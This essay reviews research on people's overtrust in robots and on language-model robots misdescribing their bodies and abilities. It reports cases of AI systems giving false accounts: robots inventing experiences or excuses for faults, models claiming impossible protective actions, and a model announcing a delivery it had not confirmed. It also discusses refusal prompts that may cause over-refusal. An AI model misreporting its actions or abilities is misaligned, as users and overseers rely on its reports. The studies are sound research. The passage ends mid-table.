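Speech can only help a robot recover from a failure if the conversation works. In Heron and Lau's study, the Misty II robot managed the dialogue without human help. Participants had to find out who had taken a missing robot by asking Misty yes-or-no questions about 24 suspects, then work out the missing robot's location from technical logs. Even in the 24 sessions the researchers considered usable, speech recognition failed in nearly a quarter of exchanges. Misty could also misunderstand words it had heard correctly, for instance by treating "orange hair" as different from the "red hair" in its description of the suspect.

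In the other five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60 per cent of exchanges, and participants skipped parts of the task. Heron and Lau had required fluent English, but they noticed before those sessions began that some participants had trouble with spoken English. A robot described as easy to talk to may therefore hardly work for some users.

The more helpful version of Misty kept offering assistance when it could not understand people, and Heron and Lau think this may have made the task more tiring. They estimated a 76 per cent probability that the helpful version's advantage in trust shrank as more exchanges failed, but the size of the effect was very uncertain. They did not treat trust scores from the five failed sessions as valid measures of trust in a working robot. This makes sense for comparing two styles of conversation, but an owner still has to decide whether to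 keep a robot that cannot understand them.

### Over days and weeks

Trust does not always keep falling as failures accumulate. In the tangram experiment, ratings after the third failure were about the same as after the first. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a Nao robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another study they cite, logistics workers came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. Such growth in trust is reasonable if people have learned when a machine goes wrong, but less so if they have only become used to it.

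In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025), 15 students began a series of four weekly conversations with an Ameca humanoid robot, and 13 completed all four. The robot used a small language model with fewer than a billion parameters and remembered details from earlier conversations.

| Average rating | First session | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|
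| Engagement | 3.79 | 4.12 |
| Sociability | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Agency | 5.17 | 5.06 |
| Disturbance (how creepy or uncanny it seemed) | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Animacy (how alive it seemed) | 3.08 | 4.85 |

Only the rise in animacy was significant. Conversations became shorter midway through the study, when the robot replied slowly and often misheard people. The students' ratings hardly reflected this, so a researcher who read only the questionnaires would have missed the problem. The robot also had no physical tasks to do, so nothing in four weeks of conversation could have corrected a false belief about what its hands could do.

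Studies in homes show more clearly what people keep using. *ELLA* (2026) reports on a robot with generative AI that told stories to young children at home for eight days. The children completed an average of 14 stories each, with a range of 4 to 30. Parents mostly blamed missed sessions on a lack of time, so lower use doesn't necessarily mean that a family was disappointed with the robot.

*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a family whose use of a home robot generally fell as the novelty wore off. Use of the robot's main activities fell less than use of extras such as jokes and dances. Many children in the study expected to keep using the main activities in the longer term. People may therefore stop using some of a robot's functions but keep using others, and total hours of use would not show the difference.

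Both studies concerned robots for conversation and learning, and neither shows whether families changed their minds about what a robot could physically do. Research on robots in public places has a similar gap. According to *RoboCafé in the Open*, most of these studies cover single encounters or combine data from different users, and few follow the same people over time. Much of this research also predates robots with language models.

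Researchers have begun to follow the same people for longer. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) observed blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, to see how they split social interactions between themselves and the robot. Like Pagliarani and colleagues, it warns that short trials can mislead because novelty fades.

Experience can correct first impressions when people see enough results. If the percentages in Komatsu and Yamada's experiment were estimates of accuracy, the low and high expectations began 26 points apart and were about 12 points apart after 100 rounds, on either side of the robots' true 60 per cent. But the students learned after every round whether the robot had been right, and they had agreed to finish the game.

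An owner at home can stop much sooner. Suppose that a robot succeeds in fetching a cup 60 per cent of the time, each attempt is independent, and owners give up on the task if the first two attempts fail. About 16 per cent of owners (0.4 × 0.4) would give up without ever seeing it succeed. Their opinion of the robot's ability would have gone from too high to too low. They might still talk to it every day, but like the neighbour who never used the better robot, they would see nothing to correct that opinion.

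## When do people rely on a robot too much?

Some people keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail. In a staged fire in 2016, people followed a guide robot that had lost its way shortly before. Such over-reliance often starts with overattribution, which means crediting a robot with something it lacks.

### Four kinds of overattribution

Penn State's *CAREER*, which describes a research project on guide robots, warns of unrealistic expectations about what a robot "sees, knows, and can do". A talking robot may also lead people to believe it cares about them.

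| What the user credits the robot with | Example | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ability | "It will catch me" | The user leans on the robot and falls |
| Perception | "It saw me fall" | The user waits for help that nobody has called |
| Knowledge and judgement | "It knows this pill is safe" | The user follows wrong advice |
| Feeling or commitment | "It cares about me" | The user comes to depend on the robot and suffers when someone takes it away |

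Correcting one of these beliefs may not correct the others. Someone who knows that a robot can't lift them may still expect it to notice a fall and recognize the fall as an emergency.

People can also rely on a robot too much without misjudging its abilities. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, cite a definition that covers underestimating either the chance of a mistake or the loss it would cause. A user might know exactly how often a robot misreads pill labels but have no idea what the wrong pill would do. (Whether a manufacturer may encourage such beliefs is a separate, ethical question.)

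### What has the robot seen?

People keep track of what others have noticed. If a friend had their back turned when the tea spilled, we warn them about the wet floor. This is harder with a robot, because its sensors may work very differently from human eyes and ears. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) use the term "perceptual belief problem" for the trouble people have working out what a robot has perceived, and therefore what it knows about its surroundings. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, they argue that this causes many difficulties in communication, since most people who meet a robot may not understand how it perceives its surroundings.

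In four experiments, 155 people watched videos of a humanoid robot. In the videos, an experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved a ball from one of two containers to the other. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it pointed to one of the containers. Participants had to judge whether the robot had noticed the switch, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms they looked at before it moved.

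The robot in the videos couldn't see. When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the ball's old location, because they assumed that the curtain blocked its view as it would a person's. When the curtain was transparent, four people expected the old location and six expected the new one, so they didn't clearly agree on whether the robot could see through it.

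In another version, the containers made distinctive noises behind the opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke concluded that all eight participants with usable eye-movement data thought the robot had heard the ball move, though the paper is inconsistent about which arm these participants looked at. Each of these groups had few usable results because fewer than half of its participants looked at either arm in time.

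People learned by watching the robot. When it repeatedly saw through the opaque curtain or failed to see through the transparent one, correct predictions rose from 26 per cent in the first trial to 64 per cent in the second, then stayed around 70 per cent. It is less certain that telling people in advance what the robot could perceive helped. With this information, 63 per cent of predictions were correct, compared with 44 per cent without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.106). The comparison included only 74 predictions, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

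The owner of a talking robot may get little of this practice. The robot answers whenever someone speaks to it, so the owner learns that its microphone works but not whether its camera covers the floor behind the sofa, and may not find out until they fall there.

### The guide robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on over-reliance, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Each participant followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know the study's real purpose or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice.

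The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red lights, pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, through a door marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly beforehand. The other 16 of the study's 42 volunteers took part in smaller trials of different failures. According to Computerworld, five people followed the robot after a researcher told them it had broken down, and two followed its directions towards a dark room piled with furniture. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the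 emergency itself.

All 13 people whose robot had made a mistake still followed it, but with a sample this small, it's possible that up to a quarter of the wider population would refuse to (the limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval). The experiment also can't show whether the earlier mistake weakened people's trust, because everyone in both groups followed the robot.

Following the robot may not have been a bad decision. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through, and the robot was pointing them to a different exit. Someone who thinks the smoky route has a 40 per cent chance of being safe should follow the robot if they think its route has a better chance, even if the robot got lost earlier. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because the robot was pointing to a place with no visible way out, but very few people took part in that trial.

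The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Its illuminated sign may have helped, since several participants mentioned it when they explained why they followed the robot. But in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants chose whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze, and its performance did affect their trust. Real smoke might make people less critical than a simulation does, and the participants in the real building might also have trusted its staff.

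### Strange requests from a faulty robot

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found a similar split between what people thought of a robot and what they did. Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. It then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flowerpot.

People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to much affect whether they did what it asked. Whether they could undo the result mattered more, as they could after putting a letter in a bin but not after pouring orange juice into soil.

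Participants seem to have considered how much harm a request could do while paying little attention to whether the robot was working properly. A sensible decision takes both into account. Someone who says a robot is unreliable and then obeys it would look well calibrated in a questionnaire but would still be relying on it too much.

### The robot or the researchers?

Both experiments are open to the same objection. People who volunteer for a study may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, that someone else will replace a ruined plant, and that nobody would allow a dangerous robot in a university building. If so, they trusted the researchers or the university, and their obedience is weak evidence of what they thought of the robot.

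Researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* describes compliance as doing something because someone asked, when one could refuse. But a person who does what a robot asks may be trusting someone other than the robot. Kannan, Yu and colleagues found a hint of this in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a very small student replication of the experiment by Salem and colleagues. Participants with faultier robots often looked to the people running the study for confirmation before risky tasks, such as throwing away a full bottle of washing-up liquid.

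In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in or out. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the 108 participants had no contact with researchers until afterwards. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves getting in this way. In one condition, the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery.

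| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People therefore do comply with robots when they don't know they are in a study, but most people who were alone refused to let the plain robot in. The delivery disguise, which combined the cookies, the logo and a spoken sentence, raised the share who let it in from 19 to 76 per cent. This fits the idea that people trust whoever seems to be behind a robot, since the disguise made the robot seem to have an employer. Students may also have assumed that any robot on their campus belonged to someone at the university.

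Some people helped the robot even though they thought it might be dangerous. In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that these people expected someone else to deal with the danger. One woman said she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. People also let human strangers through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents got airport employees to let them into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

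*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* compared robot and human coaches who asked people to keep practising a task after they said they wanted to stop. Most people complied with the robots, but more complied with the human. This doesn't establish that people defer less to a coach because it is a robot, since a human coach may also seem to represent the researchers more directly.

Simulated evacuations in which researchers changed only the robot's behaviour provide stronger evidence that the robot itself matters. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would follow a robot's directions when a crowd was going elsewhere. More people followed it if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that a robot that led the way to an exit persuaded more people than a series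 of robots that each pointed to the next. Trust in the experimenter or the building can't explain these differences, because the experimenter and the building stayed the same.

A robot's influence also depends on who else is there. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes another simulation, in which most people followed a crowd running to a different exit instead of following the robot. Wagner also cites a staged evacuation by another team in which only about 12 per cent of people followed a physical robot. The unanimous result from 2016 may therefore apply mainly to people who have no other evacuees to follow.

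None of these studies fully answers the objection. A direct test would compare a robot with an ordinary illuminated arrow pointing the same way through the same smoke. If everyone followed the arrow too, we could learn little about robots in particular from the original result. The test would still need a believable emergency, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) warns that data from an unconvincing one may not be valid.

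### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People can also come to rely too much on a robot that has never failed them. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Every day, they chose between a trip with no phone connection and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the cat and make an emergency call if the robot had failed.

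As the robot kept feeding the cat successfully, trust rose quickly and people checked less often. In the fourth week, it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the day trips. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect compared with people's own experience. The cat was imaginary, so participants may have taken more risks than they would with a real one.

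People can reasonably check a robot less often as its successes add up, but a short record is weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that fails on 3 per cent of days has a 53 per cent chance of getting through three weeks without a failure (0.97<sup>21</sup>). Over a year, it is almost certain to fail at least once. Three weeks without a failure can give its owner good reason to trust it, but not enough to leave a cat alone with it for a month.

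### Robots with language models

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues says that language models "often exacerbate overtrust and overreliance". According to the review, this happens because personal, human-like conversation makes people trust a robot more readily, and a confident manner can hide the model's uncertainty. It also warns that the model may give false or inconsistent answers.

The review cites five studies for this claim. They concern a robotic wellbeing coach that tries to repair its conversational mistakes, an educational robot for children and parents, a robot that asks questions in university classes, the non-verbal signs that someone needs an explanation, and a robot that acts curious. These topics are relevant to trust, but the review's discussion of overtrust gives no figures for how often people relied on a robot when they shouldn't have. The claim is plausible, but it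 isn't a measured effect of language models.

Researchers could measure such an effect by having a robot, with and without a language model, give some wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. In their robot-dog experiment, Manor and colleagues counted how many wrong answers people accepted, but the robot could not speak.

In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues tested ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot, with 28 older adults at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. One group used a version with an older dialogue system, and another used a version with a language model.

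| | Older dialogue system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful interactions | 9 of 36 (25%) | 70 of 94 (74%) |
| Robot failed to understand | 17 of 36 (47%) | 16 of 94 (17%) |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 40.0 | 60.4 |

People also found the second version more acceptable, which was reasonable because it worked much better. The language model may not explain the whole difference, because different people tried each version and the researchers had also improved other parts of the robot.

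A quarter of the interactions with the language model still failed, and some failures are harder to notice than others. If a robot says that it doesn't understand, the patient can ask a nurse. In one of the study's examples of an inappropriate answer, the robot replies to a patient's question about an appointment with the hospital's opening hours, and a confused patient might act on that. The published figures suggest that errors other than failures to understand also fell, from 25 to 13 per cent of interactions. The researchers measured performance, engagement and opinions of the robot, but not whether anyone believed a wrong answer.

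### Children, older adults and people with dementia

A talking toy can do so little physically that a child is unlikely to be hurt by expecting it to lift or catch them. The other three kinds of overattribution are more worrying. A child might follow the toy's advice about something dangerous, assume it will tell a parent about an accident, or believe it would be sad if left alone.

The evidence on children is mostly about how well the robots work and how much families use them. In their review, Wang and colleagues cite the study of the educational robot as an example of language models failing at spatial and numerical reasoning. Such mistakes matter more if a child can't recognise them, which is one reason to involve parents. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily harm a child, and they don't report how often children learned something false. In the home trials of storytelling and school-activity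 robots, many children kept using them, which could reflect either a good product or an unhealthy attachment.

For older adults, the greatest physical risk is probably a fall. ARI is 1.65 metres tall and has jointed arms, so an unsteady patient might reach for it as they would for a nurse, although robots of this type are designed mainly for social interaction. The Paris study did not measure this harm and does not report any such accident, but it is reasonable for designers to plan for one.

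That study also excluded people with severe cognitive impairment and anyone with current delusions or hallucinations. These people might find it hardest to tell what a robot perceives or whether it has feelings, so good results from the other patients may not apply to them.

Wang and colleagues write that personalised robots can create emotional dependence in vulnerable users, and that suddenly withdrawing a robot can cause significant harm. They cite a 2025 paper in which Hsu and colleagues reflected on three years of robot research with people living with dementia. Such experience is a good reason to plan carefully for the end of a study, but it does not show how common the harm is, as a comparison of many patients with and without a robot might.

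Distress at losing a robot also doesn't prove that someone had false beliefs about it. People can miss a pet, a daily routine or a radio without misunderstanding what it is. To find out whether such beliefs caused the distress, researchers would need to ask people what they thought the robot felt or had promised, using questions that someone with dementia could answer.

### Relying too little

Robinette and colleagues originally wanted to know whether people would trust a rescue robot at all. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, or ignore a nearby exit and go to the entrance they know. According to Wagner, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began following the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. People may therefore die if only 12 per cent of them follow a guide robot, even if its directions are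 always right.

People can also be put off a robot because it once lacked an ability it now has, or because it lacks one it never needed. The low ratings for the first version of ARI were fair, since it failed in three-quarters of interactions. But a patient who refused to try the second version after meeting the first would have missed a much better robot.

Whether someone relies on a robot too much also depends on what they would otherwise do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older woman's alarm pendant gets help after 80 per cent of falls and a robot does so after 60 per cent. If the two fail independently and she uses both, she gets help after 92 per cent of falls (1 − 0.2 × 0.4). She gets help after 80 per cent if she refuses the robot, and after 60 per cent if she stops wearing the pendant because the robot seems attentive.

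## Why does a language model misdescribe its own body?

The woman who stopped wearing her pendant might first have asked the robot whether it would notice if she fell. A language model can answer yes even if it has no information about where the robot's camera points. It produces text that fits the conversation, and facts about the robot's body affect that text only if engineers supply them.

### Text by people with bodies

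Most of the text that language models learn from was written by people, who usually take for granted a body that can see, swim and wipe up a spill. A model that learns to continue their sentences learns to write as if it had the same body. People also find out when they have promised too much, for example when a wardrobe they offered to move turns out to be too heavy. But as *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* points out, language models do not observe the physical consequences of what they generate.

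A persona can strengthen this tendency. For their second study, with 28 older adults, Irfan and colleagues replaced Furhat's short persona with "Linda", an empathetic companion who recognises people's feelings and talks about "her own experiences". Linda had no experiences outside these conversations. The robot's software detected users' emotions, but it saved the results for later analysis instead of adding them to the prompt. The only other additions to the prompt since the first study were the place, date and time, so it still contained nothing about the robot's body.

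In the first study, with six people, an invented detail could become part of the robot's persona. After each conversation, GPT-3.5 summarised the information it had about Furhat, and the software added the summary to the prompt for later users. If the robot told one person that it loved the sea, its prompt could later list this as a fact. Irfan and colleagues removed the feature before the second study, for consistency and privacy.

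The language model, the loudspeaker and the motors are separate components, so the model may also receive no information about what the others did. That is why, when the participant objected after Linda recited a song's lyrics, Linda insisted that it had sung them. The transcript showed a request to sing followed by lyrics, as it would have if the lyrics had been sung, so the claim was consistent with everything the model had received.

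### What robots get wrong about themselves

Invented experience is the easiest error to find in the transcripts. Furhat told one man 12 times in a row that it loved swimming in the sea too. It told another that it would definitely try to visit Africa. He recommended the trip and asked where it had last travelled. These claims mostly copied what the user had just said they liked. A newer model made a similar mistake in the small-talk experiment by Pineda and colleagues. When someone asked the robot arm whether it was the one they saw when walking past another building, it replied, "Yes, that's likely me."

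A robot may also claim to perceive something it cannot. During a snowstorm, Linda told a participant that the weather was sunny. The prompt gave the model the time and the city, but no weather report or view from a window.

A language model with no information about its robot may also offer help that the robot can't give. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. The model might answer "I can vacuum that up for you", which is a normal thing for a person to say but useless from a robot that can't operate a vacuum cleaner.

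Some robots report actions that they have not performed. One robot, Linda, sometimes went silent because GPT-3.5 had returned an empty response and a bug stopped the robot from saying anything. When participants remarked on the silence, Linda told one that it had been trying to find information about the weather, and another that it had been lost in thought about their beautiful boat. Irfan and colleagues called these replies good repairs, and the replies did keep the conversation going, but they were false explanations of a fault. If a robot explained a dropped cup this way, its owner would not find out whether its grip had failed.

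The opposite error, denying an ability the robot has, is harder to document. Developers often train chatbots to say that they are only software, and a robot with a working gripper could repeat this when someone asks it to pick up a spoon. Irfan and colleagues avoided ChatGPT for their robot because its answers typically began with a disclaimer that, as an artificial intelligence, it had no preferences or feelings. That disclaimer may well be true, so it doesn't deny a real ability. But a model that learned to describe itself as a text assistant could easily be wrong about a body that engineers attached later.

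### How often it happens

Irfan and colleagues found false or outdated information in 11 of the 28 conversations with Linda, up to three times in each. The count includes wrong bus times and a restaurant that did not exist as well as exaggerated abilities, so it does not measure the rate of false self-description. It is also rough, because two people coded the conversations for disruptions of all kinds and their agreement was low (0.17, where 1 is perfect). The published figures come from the more experienced coder.

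In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) measured how often much newer language models claimed that they were taking, or could take, an action that was impossible for them, such as calling the police. Lee gave eight models, which could only write text, the role of assistant at places such as a water park, a bar and a library, without saying what the assistant could do. The models then read about an injury or a dispute, either in a request for help from one person or in an exchange between the people involved. One model playing a flight attendant's assistant wrote, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand".

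Each model went through each of the 17 situations 100 times, for 13,600 sessions in all. Averaging Lee's figures over the eight models gives these rates:

| Sessions with an impossible claim | One person asks for help | Several people speak |
|---|---|---|
| Six disputes and injuries at a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library | 30% | 80% |
| Burn from hot coffee on a flight | 28% | 33% |
| Violence between partners | 0% | 8% |

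The averages hide large differences between models. On the flight, with a human crew member present, GPT-5.6 never claimed to act, while Grok 4.5 claimed to every time.

Lee suggests that the models infer their abilities from the role. A real water-park assistant could call security, so a model in that role writes as if it can too. Training also pushes models to help in every situation, but it leaves them unprepared for most situations where they cannot act. The exceptions are well-known emergencies, such as domestic violence, where they learn to refer people to a hotline. This would account for the low rates in the bottom row, though Lee presents it as an interpretation and did not test it directly.

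Lee recommends telling models where their abilities end, but no condition in the experiment did so. Each situation had only one wording, and the versions with several speakers came with extra instructions about answer format, which may have contributed to the higher rates. Under the strict definition used, offering to call the staff counted as a false claim, but telling the user to call them did not. That distinction matters to someone lying on the floor, because an offer of help may stop them from shouting for a neighbour.

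### SayCan

Robot engineers ran into impossible offers early, and *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* presented a solution in 2022, called SayCan. The language model does not write freely. It assigns a probability to each skill on the robot's list, according to how well the skill would serve as the next step. A second network estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete that skill. It learned this from attempts that scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the score it expects is a probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

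score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed now)

Suppose someone has spilled tea and the robot cannot yet see a sponge. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

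The language model alone would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. SayCan sends the robot to find one, adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again. With a sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, and SayCan would then choose that skill.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of 101 instructions and carried out 74 per cent successfully. Without the success estimates, it planned 67 per cent correctly. The estimates helped most with the 11 instructions that depended on what the robot had already done, such as putting down a can that it might or might not be holding. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly with the estimates and 2 without them.

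SayCan also somewhat improved what the robot said. The robot answered requests with a numbered plan made up of its own skills, so it could not offer to do something it had no skill for, such as vacuuming. But the plan didn't show how likely it was to work. When skills for opening and closing drawers were added, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only a third of them.

The robot cannot get that warning from the scores, because it uses them only to rank the skills. If every success estimate in the table were ten times lower, "find a sponge" would still come first, with a 9 per cent chance of working, and the robot would still set off to find one.

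The language model in SayCan was also unreliable at signalling that a task was finished. The robot stopped when the model chose "done" as the next step, and the model chose it because it was a likely continuation of the text. On long tasks, most failures occurred because the model chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when an unsure robot should ask for help. The language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

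The method needs a calibration set, here 400 example situations for which someone has marked the right step. For each one, KnowNo calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right step, which is high when the model did badly. It then sorts the 400 scores. If the user wants the robot to be right 85 per cent of the time, the cutoff is the 341st smallest score, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.80, then in a new situation KnowNo keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.

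Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. If the figures are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays in the set and the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee holds if the new situation is of the same sort as the 400 examples. Its result is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so there is at least a 341 in 401 chance that it is no higher than the cutoff and the right step is in the set. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff to be 99 per cent sure of the guarantee for their particular 400 examples. The method works even if the model is poor. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, but KnowNo still met its target by asking for help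 in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

But the guarantee depends on several assumptions. New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, which is doubtful when a robot moves to another home. The person must answer the robot's questions correctly. Above all, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. The 85 per cent is also an average, so a robot could meet it while handling bowls perfectly and medicines badly.

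Ren and colleagues' results show how much that last assumption matters. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, their robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covered which bowl the robot chose, but not whether it could grip it. KnowNo does have the robot ask a question when it is unsure. However, a robot with a faulty gripper that asked "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" would imply that it could pick up either.

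### Recognising impossible requests

More recent work tests whether robot planners notice when they cannot do something. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs of indoor scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. Some mentioned objects that were not there, some were ambiguous, and 1,067 required a sense that the robot lacked, such as smell. The prompt listed the robot's abilities as seeing through a camera, handling objects and moving around.

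The best of six leading models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39 per cent of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did so in 16.5 per cent. When the request needed a missing sense, the rates ranged from 7 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 often invented an object to act on, or proposed to squeeze or lift something to learn what it could not sense. More reasoning did not reliably help. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a little reasoning raised the rate for missing senses from 26 to 41 per cent, but at the highest reasoning setting the rate was 25 per cent.

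Listing the robot's abilities in the prompt was therefore not enough to keep the models within them. The rest of the prompt may have encouraged the models to exceed those abilities, because it told them to respond as a robot trying to complete the task. When Yeke and colleagues added explicit permission to decline, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's rate of appropriate responses rose from 18 to 91 per cent on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the sample called for a refusal or a question, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether the new prompt also made the robot deny abilities it had.

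*Cartender* (2026) gives an idea of that trade-off in a system that drives a car according to spoken-style instructions. The system scores how well each instruction fits the scene. Given one feasible and one infeasible instruction, it scores the feasible one higher about 86 per cent of the time. When it used this score to limit the influence of poor instructions, the share of infeasible instructions it carried out fell from 53 to 14 per cent. In a separate test, however, the share of feasible instructions it carried out also fell, from 62 to 44 per cent.

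The system also "provides no explicit refusal". If a passenger asked for an impossible turn, the car would not make it, and the passenger would have to guess whether it had misheard the request, rejected it or was waiting for a gap in the traffic.

Other researchers train robots to refuse. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, built a dataset of more than 14,000 examples that includes six kinds of defective instruction for a robot arm to reject, among them unsafe and physically impossible ones. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) also pairs impossible commands with spoken explanations of why the robot cannot carry them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the commands and the explanations from pictures of the scene. A model can judge from a picture that there is no banana on the table, but it is less likely to judge correctly how far a particular arm can reach, so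 a robot trained on such replies may fluently give wrong reasons.

### Estimating success

Most household requests are neither impossible nor certain to succeed, so a robot needs to estimate its chance of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) derives this estimate from the network that moves the robot. Some of these networks give each possible movement a probability, much as a language model does with words, and the method combines the probabilities of the chosen movements into one confidence score. It then compares these scores with the results of a small number of real attempts and fits a curve to correct them. If the robot succeeds in only six of every ten attempts that score around 0.9, the curve changes 0.9 to 0.6.

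*VLAConf* (2026) instead bases its estimate on the network's internal activity, so it also works for robots whose networks do not choose movements in this way. It can revise the estimate while the robot is working, for instance if a grasp starts to look different from the successful ones it learned from.

Either number can be wrong in a new home. When the researchers moved SayCan from the mock kitchen to a real one, its planning hardly got worse, but its rate of successful execution fell from 74 to 60 per cent. A robot that had calibrated its confidence in the mock kitchen could have overstated its chances of success in the real one.

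### From choosing actions to choosing words

Suppose a robot's controller correctly estimates a 0.6 chance of carrying a hot cup without spilling it. The planner uses this estimate, finds no better way to bring the tea, and sends the robot to fetch it. The owner then asks whether the robot can manage a full cup. If the language model never receives the estimate, it answers "Of course", as a helpful person would, and gives the owner a false assurance even though the planner took the risk into account.

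A success estimate makes a robot's speech more honest only if it controls what the robot says. The simplest way to do this is to add the estimate to the prompt, along with the list of skills. The prompting guidelines by Ashok and colleagues similarly aim to ground a persona in the robot. But Yeke and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not follow the description of its body in its prompt. A stricter design would look up the estimate before the model replies and let it promise the tea only if the estimate is above a set level, such as the 80 per cent at which letting the robot carry the cup became worthwhile in the earlier example. Below that level, the robot would have to mention the risk or decline.

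Reporting that an action succeeded requires different evidence from predicting that it will. An estimate of 0.95 before the robot sets off justifies saying that it will probably succeed, but not saying afterwards that it did. The software first has to check the result, for example with a camera, a pressure sensor in the gripper or a question to the user. The model that announced a butter delivery in *Butter-Bench* and left six seconds later had no confirmation that anyone had taken the butter. A program that withheld the word "delivered" until the person confirmed receipt would have prevented the false report without any change to the language model or the robot's hardware.

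## How can a robot show its limits honestly?

Suppose an older woman tells her household robot, "Bring me my medicine." The robot can drive to the kitchen, pick up a small box and carry it back. But it can't read small print, and three similar boxes of tablets are on the counter. Its reply may determine whether she checks the label before taking a tablet.

### Four replies to one request

| Reply | What she learns | What she might do |
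|---|---|---|
| "Of course, I'll bring it right away." | Nothing about the labels | Take a tablet without checking |
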